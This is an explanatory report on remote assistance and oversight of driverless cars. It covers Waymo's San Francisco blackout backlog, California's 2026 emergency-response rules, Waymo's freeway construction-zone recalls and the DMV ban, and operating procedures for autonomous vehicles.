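All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles evaluate a worker's advice and will not follow it if doing so would be unsafe. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and their software blocks commands that have expired. In a Waymo example, a worker proposes a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to ride into that path. The worker's picture may be a quarter of a second old, but the car's own sensors detect the cyclist.

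The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) points to a case in which this check failed. According to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

The car can best check advice about things it detects well. If a suggested path runs through a solid object, the lidar detects the object and the car does not move. But if the car's software cannot tell whether a bus is loading children, and a remote worker wrongly answers that it is not, the car has little basis for rejecting the answer. One case cannot establish how often workers answer wrongly, but it does show that bad advice can cause harm even when the car is able to reject advice.

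### What the companies allow

The letters and the follow-up answers that Markey's office collected show what each company allows its remote workers to do. The delays are one-way transmission times over the link and don't include the time a person needs to think.

| Company | What a remote worker may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
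| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that describes direct control of its driverless cars. A worker can take over only after every other option has failed and when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The car's software must grant access, and it then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that a worker can move a badly placed car immediately instead of waiting for a recovery crew or a police officer.

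Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. If a car is stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Standards also draw the line between remote assistance and remote driving differently. BSI Flex 1887, a 2024 British standard on people who operate vehicles remotely, uses "remote operation" as the umbrella term and places the remote driver outside the vehicle. SAE International's definition also covers a person inside the vehicle who drives it from somewhere other than the driver's seat. The industry group 5GAA uses the terms "direct" and "indirect" control. Shi and colleagues propose drawing the line by how the vehicle processes input from the control centre rather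 than by the worker's job title.

Waymo had about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars, though some cars will be charging or parked. About half the workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half are in two cities in the Philippines. Only US staff handle collisions and other complex events. Shifts vary by company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

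### Delay, view and speed

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car, which keeps moving during both delays. By Motional's figures, these delays total 0.38 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 5.3 metres. Motional's cars avoid this risk because the company uses its link only for advice, but a car driven remotely over the same link would face it.

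| Total delay | 10 mph (16 km/h) | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.4 m | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.3 m | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.2 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

The remote driver's reaction time adds to the link delay. With a total link delay of 0.3 seconds, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a remotely driven car needs about 41 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 37 metres for a driver in the car with the same reaction time. From Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the remotely driven car needs less than 10 metres.

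A poor view can restrict a remote driver's speed more than the delay does. A remote driver has only compressed video from the cameras, whereas someone in the driver's seat can turn their head and feel the car brake or slide. Under the same assumptions, a remote driver who can make out an obstacle 40 metres ahead can drive at up to 49 km/h and still stop in time. If darkness or a weak connection halves that distance, the limit drops to 29 km/h. With the 40-metre view, raising the delay from 0.3 to 1 second would lower the limit only from 49 to about 42 km/h.

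Delay can make a remote driver oversteer. A driver who sees the car drifting right turns the wheel left, sees no effect for a moment and turns further. The car then swings too far left, and the next correction is late as well. Variable delay is worse than constant delay because the driver cannot learn to allow for it.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance. This difference between driving and assistance weakens the office's criticism of Waymo's Philippine staff. Their link is 100 milliseconds slower than the American one, which matters little when a stationary car waits several seconds for a person to read the scene. The extra delay would matter in remote driving, because a car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres in that time.

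### When the link drops

In remote driving, losing the connection altogether is a worse problem than delay. Brettin and colleagues explain that a second network does not solve it, because the manufacturer can fit two modems but controls neither the cell towers nor how many other people are using them. A power failure can also shut down the towers of competing networks at the same time, a common-cause failure like those that disable duplicate brakes.

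Developers often present remote driving as a way to get a car through places its automation cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues find a contradiction in this, because remote driving is needed only where the automation can't cope, yet the car depends on that same automation as a backup if the remote link is lost.

Their 2026 proposal therefore permits remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. An onboard system built only for that manoeuvre would need fewer capabilities than a fully automated one. In roadworks, it would have to detect workers and find a clear place to stop, but it would not have to interpret a flagger's gestures or identify which temporary lane leads back to the road.

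The proposal would rule out some trips that remote driving is meant to allow, including any route where the vehicle could only brake blindly in its lane. That seems a reasonable trade-off for not depending on the connection. The proposal also departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system, with no dedicated system for it. The paper works through an example but reports no vehicle tests, so it does not show how much a dedicated stopping system would cost or how well one would work.

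Other approaches reduce the risk without removing it. In the "free corridor" method, the remote driver must keep enough clear road ahead for the car to stop on its own if the signal is lost. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to detect the loss and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the corridor must be 11 metres long at 30 km/h and 28 metres at 50 km/h. The corridor protects whatever is in front of the car but not a motorcyclist behind it. Route planners can also keep remotely driven cars on roads with good coverage and slow them where it is weaker.

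Rules are moving in the same direction. Germany now permits remotely driven vehicles on public roads within an area that the operator must define by geography, network coverage, weather and traffic. Its regulation requires a minimal risk manoeuvre function but does not specify how it must work. BSI Flex 1886, the companion to BSI Flex 1887, goes further and requires enough onboard self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre when the link degrades or fails. It describes stopping in a straight line as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

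### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Remote assistance can fail when too many cars need it at once, even if every car can stop safely and every link works. This happened to Waymo when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of the city's traffic lights.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

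Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission allow a fairly detailed reconstruction. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January, and the city responded two weeks later in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
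| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual volume, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send an ambulance to the area of Natoma and 7th Streets; a stalled Waymo stops it on the way |
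| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue near a working fire |
| 5:53 pm | That dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again to ask when a crew will reach the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled robotaxis |

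The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's records do not show what happened to the patient.

The hotline meant for dealing with stalled cars was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

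The city identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low, because dispatchers and drivers had more urgent work than filling in reports. However, the power cut would also have caused some of the congestion.

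Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars evidently stopped more than once, and some stops had ordinary causes such as traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, not cars.

After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews had to collect the car in the other cases, of which the county counted at least 63. The percentage is a poor measure of obstruction, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on counts the same as one that stood for two minutes. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

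### How a queue gets out of hand

The speed with which the backlog grew is easier to understand with a calculation. Waymo has not disclosed how many requests arrived per minute or how long each took, so all the inputs here are assumptions:

- 70 workers are on duty, and all of them can answer this type of request.
- Each request takes 30 seconds.
- 200 new requests arrive every minute.

The 70 workers each clear two requests a minute, or 140 in total. With 200 requests arriving each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than four minutes for help with a question that takes 30 seconds to answer.

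| New requests per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a car joining then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | None |
| 150 | 100 | 0.7 min |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 min |
| 280 | 1,400 | 10 min |

The table assumes a steady stream of requests. It shows why a service can seem comfortably staffed until shortly before it fails. At 100 requests a minute almost nobody waits, but if demand doubles, the wait becomes several times longer than the task. The queue also remains for a while after demand falls back to 100 a minute. The workers can then clear only 40 of the 600 waiting requests each minute, so they need another 15 minutes to catch up.

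Real queues differ from this one in ways that partly cancel out. A waiting car makes no new requests because it does not reach another dark junction. If all 600 requests came from the blackout area, they would account for nearly three quarters of the 829 cars there, and new requests would already have slowed. But stalled cars also obstruct other cars, which then need advice. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam requires freeing particular cars first, which a system that treats each request separately may not do.

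Soon after the event, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also considered whether the cars had lost their connection or rejected everything the workers suggested. Waymo's later filing supports the queue explanation, and a general loss of communication is unlikely because a large share of the cars eventually drove on.

Companies can normally pool their remote staff because different cars usually need help at different times. A blackout removes that advantage because hundreds of cars need the same confirmation at once, much as a single fault stranded many robotaxis in Wuhan three months later. Requiring confirmation was a sensible precaution for each car, but nobody seems to have worked out what would happen when all the cars in a district needed it together.

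### What Waymo has changed

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes by the end of January. An internal alert now signals a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they request fewer confirmations.

In the queue above, the second change would help more. If the marking cuts requests from 200 to 100 a minute, no backlog forms. To get the same result by adding staff, Waymo would need about 30 more qualified workers at their desks within minutes. An alert is useful only if it leads to quick action, and taking cars off the road is slow, as shown by the complaints, which peaked after Waymo had suspended the service.

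At a hearing on 2 March, company representatives apologised and described further measures, including more training for hotline staff and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first. Triage matters because a car in front of an ambulance needs help sooner than one in a quiet side street. Other companies describe similar precautions. Zoox, for example, tracks how busy its remote workers are and, if needed, will call in more staff, pass requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars in service.

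Marking a blackout solves the problem of dark signals, but an earthquake could raise many questions at once about rubble, closed bridges and evacuation routes, none with a prepared answer. San Francisco therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size and joint exercises to test them. No public test has yet shown how Waymo's new system would perform in another large outage.

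A simpler safeguard would be to limit how long the car waits. If no answer came within, say, 60 seconds, the car could cross as it would at a four-way stop or pull over to the kerb. Smith says that a car that instead pauses in a live lane in a way no human driver would arguably belongs at Level 3, because it depends on a remote person to resolve the situation. On that view, Waymo's difficulty on 20 December started with the cars' fallback behaviour, which then led to a shortage of remote-assistance workers.

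### The case for remote help and its critics

The companies' strongest argument is that advice combines human judgement with the car's faster reactions. A person can see at once that a road closure is unusual, while the car remains responsible for braking and avoiding people. Aurora also cites a security benefit. Because its lorries accept no remote steering or braking commands, an intruder who broke into the advice channel could not drive one. This protection is limited by how well the lorry detects harmful advice.

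Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which confirmed that the programme followed industry best practice for remote assistance. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving. Waymo's description does not mention a test of what happens when requests exceed capacity.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars in an interview with Fortune (2025). This fits the evidence well, because the cars crossed most dark signals correctly and the problems came from a confirmation rule, a limited pool of workers and a late decision to suspend the service. However, it slightly understates the software's role, since the cars' programming kept them waiting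 in the road.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, wants government to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The San Francisco blackout supports her position. A company saves money by staffing for ordinary days, but ambulance patients and bus passengers bear some of the harm on the rare bad day, so the company has too little reason to pay for spare capacity.

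Markey's objections concern what the public is allowed to know about remote assistance. He accepts that it is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but in March 2026 he asked NHTSA to investigate it (Markey, 2026). He also criticises Waymo for employing workers in the Philippines who hold Philippine, not American, driving licences. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules. The criticism has some force for questions about traffic law, such as when to stop for a school bus, though Markey's report does not establish where the worker in the school bus case was based or which licence they held.

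### The dispute over disclosure

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars receive remote help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number would be uninformative because cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility said that companies count different things, so comparisons could mislead.

According to Motional's letter, about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 percent. The drop suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, though the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew. Without the total number of requests, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars need less help overall.

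Because the figures are hard to compare, they should be defined properly, and companies in one industry could do this. The number of times per 1,000 miles that a car stands in traffic waiting for a remote worker would be a better measure of autonomy than a count of all requests. For emergencies, the useful figures are the longest waiting times and the number of requests a company can handle at its busiest hour. Waymo withholds its ratio of workers to cars, but its published figures of 70 workers and 3,000 cars give about one worker for every 43 cars.

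Waymo has already shifted its position on disclosing stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at the commission's conference on 9 January, the company claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential. Three weeks later it voluntarily released the total but still claimed confidentiality for its regular quarterly reports. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

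San Francisco wants the number, location and duration of such stops to be public. Its case is stronger than Markey's case for publishing every request, because a stop in a traffic lane is visible to everyone behind it and reveals little about how the software works. The city needs the locations to route ambulances around places where cars tend to get stuck, such as streets near the companies' depots.

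## Orders from police, firefighters, passengers and regulators

When a police officer closes a street, a driverless car complies only if its software recognises the officer or the company's staff pass the order on. Firefighters, passengers and regulators face similar obstacles. Each group has a different way of getting an order to the car, and the time needed ranges from about a second to several weeks.

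| Who gives the order | How it reaches the car | Time needed | Protection against impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer directing traffic | Cameras and software interpret the gesture | A second or two, if it works | Little, though the car can check that the way is clear |
| Firefighter or officer beside the car | Phone or voice link to remote staff | In California, up to 30 seconds to reach a person, plus the time to move the car | Staff can question the caller and look through the cameras |
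| Emergency official clearing an area | Electronic message to the company | In California, up to two minutes for the company's instruction, plus the drive out | The official and the company set up the channel beforehand |
| Passenger | Button or voice link | Until the car finds a place to stop | The person has to be in the car or have access to the account |
| Regulator | Written order to the company | Days to weeks | The company can check the order with the agency |

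### When the officer disappears from view

To follow a gesture, a car has to recognize that a person is directing traffic, work out what the gesture means and determine whether it applies to this car. Tandon and colleagues describe the recognition problems, but even a car that interprets the gesture correctly can stop obeying it too soon.

On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo robotaxi to stop. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of Waymo's recall filing, the car stopped, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

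The car had recognised the order but stopped following it when it lost sight of the person who gave it. An emergency stop on a factory robot avoids this error because it stays in force until someone resets it. Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that recall had worked, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

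If an order to stop persists, the car also needs a rule for when the order ends. An officer may walk away without waving the car through, and a car that waits indefinitely would block the junction the officer was trying to clear. One reasonable design would keep the car stopped until the officer signals again or a remote worker has looked at the scene.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. To limit the danger, the car should stop for almost anyone but go only if its sensors show that the way is clear, because a false order to go can cause a crash, while a false order to stop usually causes only a delay.

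Robotaxis are easy to obstruct. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that activists immobilised them in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Someone who wants to threaten a passenger can also stop the car from moving by standing in front of it, so remote staff need a way to intervene when someone seems to be blocking the car maliciously.

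### What California requires since July 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. On 28 April 2026 it adopted new rules, partly to carry out a 2024 state law that responded to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials. The adopted text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, imposes these duties from 1 July 2026 on companies that deploy Level 4 and 5 vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes):

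- The company must staff an emergency phone line whenever a car is on a public road. Someone who knows the car's situation has to answer within 30 seconds.
- Officials near the car must be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
- Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Within two minutes of receiving an official's electronic message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The direction stays in force for as long as the official specifies.

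The 30-second limit for answering calls seems achievable. Even in the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo only about six times an hour, so a few people assigned only to that line could probably have answered promptly. But the rule sets no deadline for moving the car once someone has answered. If the car has a fault and nobody at the scene can drive it, the official still has to wait for a recovery crew.

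The two-minute limit likewise applies to the company's instruction. A robotaxi at 40 km/h travels 1.3 kilometres in that time, far enough to drive through a fire scene. The department's announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter outcome, in which cars inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The adopted text requires the company to issue a direction, which is easier to prove than whether the area is clear of its cars. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned its definition of an avoidance area with state law after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

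An emergency agency has to tell a company in advance that it wants to send these messages, and the company then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. This gives the company time to verify the senders, since a forged message could pull every robotaxi out of a district. But a fire department that first asks during a wildfire could wait six weeks.

### Taking the wheel at the scene

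If the car has a steering wheel, the quickest way to clear a blocked street may be for a firefighter to get in and drive. The department's announcement lists access to manual override systems among the requirements, but the adopted text sets rules for such a system only if the car has one. In that case, the system must let police and firefighters immobilise or move the car as an emergency requires, and the manufacturer must train them to use it.

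Companies also have to give first responders a plan for dealing with their vehicles. According to the California State Assembly, the plan must explain how to approach the car safely, determine whether it is driving itself, disconnect its electrical power and remove it from the road. A fire crew may deal with several companies' cars, so procedures that differ between models will be hard to remember in an emergency.

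A manual override also has to keep thieves out, because a robotaxi that anyone could switch to manual driving from the driver's seat would be easy to steal. Requiring approval from a remote worker prevents this as long as the phone network works, but an earthquake or power cut may disable the network when crews most need the override. A physical key or code would work offline, although the company would have to replace it on many cars if someone copied it.

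The new rules also allow heavy driverless lorries on California's roads, but the 30-second and two-minute duties do not apply to them. Remote staff must follow first responders' directions when a closure requires a detour. If the detour conflicts with limits on height, length or weight, the company must make sure the lorry can park legally while someone checks whether it can use the route safely. This exception to immediate obedience is sensible because an officer directing traffic off a freeway may not notice that a lorry is too tall for the next bridge.

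### The passenger's stop button

A passenger in a Waymo car can end the trip early with a button on the cabin screen or in the phone app. The car does not stop immediately but looks for a place to pull over. If the nearest free kerb is 200 metres away, a car at 30 km/h needs 24 seconds to reach it. On a freeway, the car may have to drive for minutes to the next exit.

An immediate stop would sometimes put passengers in more danger. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May 2026 on which his car sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He feared that he and his fiancée would die. A button that stopped the car immediately could have left them among construction vehicles or in the path of fast traffic. A remote worker who could hear the passengers, see the cones and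 direct the car to a safe place would have been more useful. California requires a two-way link so that passengers can get help from remote staff if a failure of the car endangers them.

Misuse by passengers is a smaller problem than misuse by strangers outside, because a passenger's request affects only one car and the car still chooses where to stop. But an unconscious passenger cannot press a button, and people outside may struggle to tell whether a passenger is ill or only asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was all right.

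### From traffic notices to fleet restrictions

An officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket, so California's new rules let the officer issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer and leave it where the car's registration papers are kept. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as involving a clear danger of injury. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 1 July 2026 as the start date. The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, almost four months before the DMV adopted the rules.

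The notice carries no set penalty. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies largely on companies to forward the notices they receive. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman argues that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, and that counting violations might be enough to change its behaviour. That would require a complete count and a regulator willing to act on it. Having police send a copy directly to the DMV would be an easy improvement.

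Companies must also report every "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The term covers a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on site or remotely. This definition would have excluded nearly all of Waymo's long stops in the San Francisco blackout, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

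The DMV's strongest new power is to restrict part of a company's operation. The agency can limit the fleet size, hours, area or types of road, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so after a series of incidents in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in Cruise's fleet.

The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit. If it finds an "imminent hazard", it can suspend or restrict the permit immediately, and a company's request for a hearing does not delay the order. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem.

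### Waymo on the freeways

The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. The events that led to the ban began in April, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first part. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the dates of the two incidents that the DMV cited in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
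|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area enter freeway lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing the fix |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
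| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV bans driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides in all its markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In May, the cars had driven between the cones that marked the closure. In its filing, Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards too highly, or both. For example, if a lorry merges towards the car, the software might rate a gap in the cones as the safer path because it gives too little weight to workers it has not yet detected. The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give more priority to avoiding them, and slow down when they might be in one.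 Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies reports that Waymo's filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The June fix clearly did not solve the problem, but it may have made such entries rarer per mile, because Waymo had expanded freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September.

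Hogan explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash further ahead. The traffic break on 6 November had no cones or closure signs, and the Waymo tried to get past before the Highway Patrol held it back. Most drivers understand that they should stay behind the police car, even if they have never seen a traffic break. Waymo could program a rule for this manoeuvre fairly easily, but that rule would not cover other improvised signals that nobody had anticipated.

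The DMV's freeway ban took effect six days after the cars entered the closed section of US 101, and three more incidents happened in that time. Waymo had acted faster in May, restricting freeway driving within a day. The advantage of the DMV's order is that Waymo cannot decide alone when to return to freeways and must first show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order also let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week. Under the old rules, the department would have had to either persuade Waymo to stay off freeways or shut down the whole service.

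One of Waymo's two November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix when it filed that recall, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other covers junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the software update for those junctions on 6 November, six months after the crash that prompted it. AutoSpies reports 4,488 recalled vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

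### What Waymo's crash rates can answer

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson calling the recalls "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety as it expands into more complex driving.

Waymo also points to its overall record. As of December 2025, it claimed 80 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. For *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, as Waymo put more of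 them on the road.

These figures are a good reason to keep allowing the cars on city streets, but they are nearly useless for judging how safely the cars handle freeway construction zones. Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers only in November 2025, so figures from the following month must come almost entirely from other roads. An average over many millions of miles would also barely reflect a danger confined to a few closed lanes, where the people at risk are workers who depend on drivers staying out.

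The lack of collisions does not show that entering a closed lane is safe either. If none of the 11 incidents in the autumn led to a crash, the true chance of a crash could still be as high as 24 percent per incident. Crash rates also do not measure whether a car obeyed an order. The Waymo that tried to pass the traffic break did not crash, but it could have reached people working on a road they believed the police had cleared.

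### Cars with no steering wheel

An officer who gets into some newer robotaxis can't steer them by hand. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, for example, has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA began investigating the Cybercab on 4 September 2026, a day after Tesla started commercial service with it in Austin, Texas, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026).

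NHTSA is examining how Tesla determined that certain federal safety standards did not apply to the Cybercab. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) puts the deployment at about 1,000 vehicles, although Texas had registered only 45 by the morning the investigation opened. A manufacturer can also petition for an exemption, which allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year without standard controls. Amazon's Zoox received one in July 2026. NHTSA has proposed ending the requirement for a manual brake pedal in self-driving cars, which could make some exemptions unnecessary.

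California accepts a car without manual controls if it meets the federal standards or has an exemption. The state's emergency rule does not require a steering wheel, because remote staff can comply by making the car move as an official directs. This depends on the car and its data link working. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, a car travels 50 metres in about 11 seconds. Zoox's remote staff advise its cars but do not drive them, so if a fault disables the automation in a Zoox car without a wheel, nobody can drive it away.

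Responders could manually steer the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin out of the way. To move a Cybercab, they would have to reach Tesla's staff, or push or tow the car. A handheld controller like the one on the Las Vegas shuttle could restore direct control, but fire crews would need to have it with them, and it would have to work when the main computer had failed. NHTSA could find that Tesla certified the Cybercab correctly without establishing how quickly a fire crew can move one that has lost power in a narrow street.

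## Checks and working procedures around the machine

Working procedures assign people to clean a driverless car's lidar, decide whether the fog is too thick for a trip and make sure nobody is under the car when it starts. These procedures are cheap to introduce and can cover hazards that no sensor detects, but each step works only if people keep carrying it out, even after months without a problem.

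### From the depot to the next software update

| Step | What it is meant to catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before departure | Dirty or misaligned sensors, worn tyres, leaking brakes | The inspector signs the form without looking |
| Weather and route check | Conditions outside the operational design domain | The limit is vague, or the weather changes later |
| Handover between crews | Faults and closed roads that only the last crew knows about | The outgoing crew forgets an item |
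| Procedure after a stop | A machine that moves while people are beside it | Someone assumes that a stationary machine will stay still |
| Approval of a software update | New errors in a program that used to work | The error is too rare to appear in tests |

An electronic self-test finds a dead sensor more reliably than a misaligned one. Suppose a knock has turned a camera by half a degree. The picture is still sharp and the camera passes its self-test. An object 10 metres away appears 9 centimetres from its true position, but one 100 metres away appears 87 centimetres off, which could put a car parked on the shoulder partly in the lane. A technician can find the error by pointing the camera at a target in a known position.

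The weather check needs a measurable limit. At BHP's Jimblebar mining hub in Western Australia, heavy rain made the roads slick and one autonomous truck slid into another, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. One truck was carrying ore at 27 km/h. At that speed, a truck needs about 9 metres to stop if it can brake at 3 m/s², but 28 metres if the surface allows only 1 m/s². The state's code of practice mentioned suspending operations "during adverse weather" but gave no other guidance on heavy rain. A rule based on a test truck's stopping distance would be easier to apply.

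The person applying the rule may also be far from where it is raining. The state regulator told Fully Loaded, an Australian trade publication, that operators control these trucks from rooms on site and in Perth, and that someone must verify local conditions.

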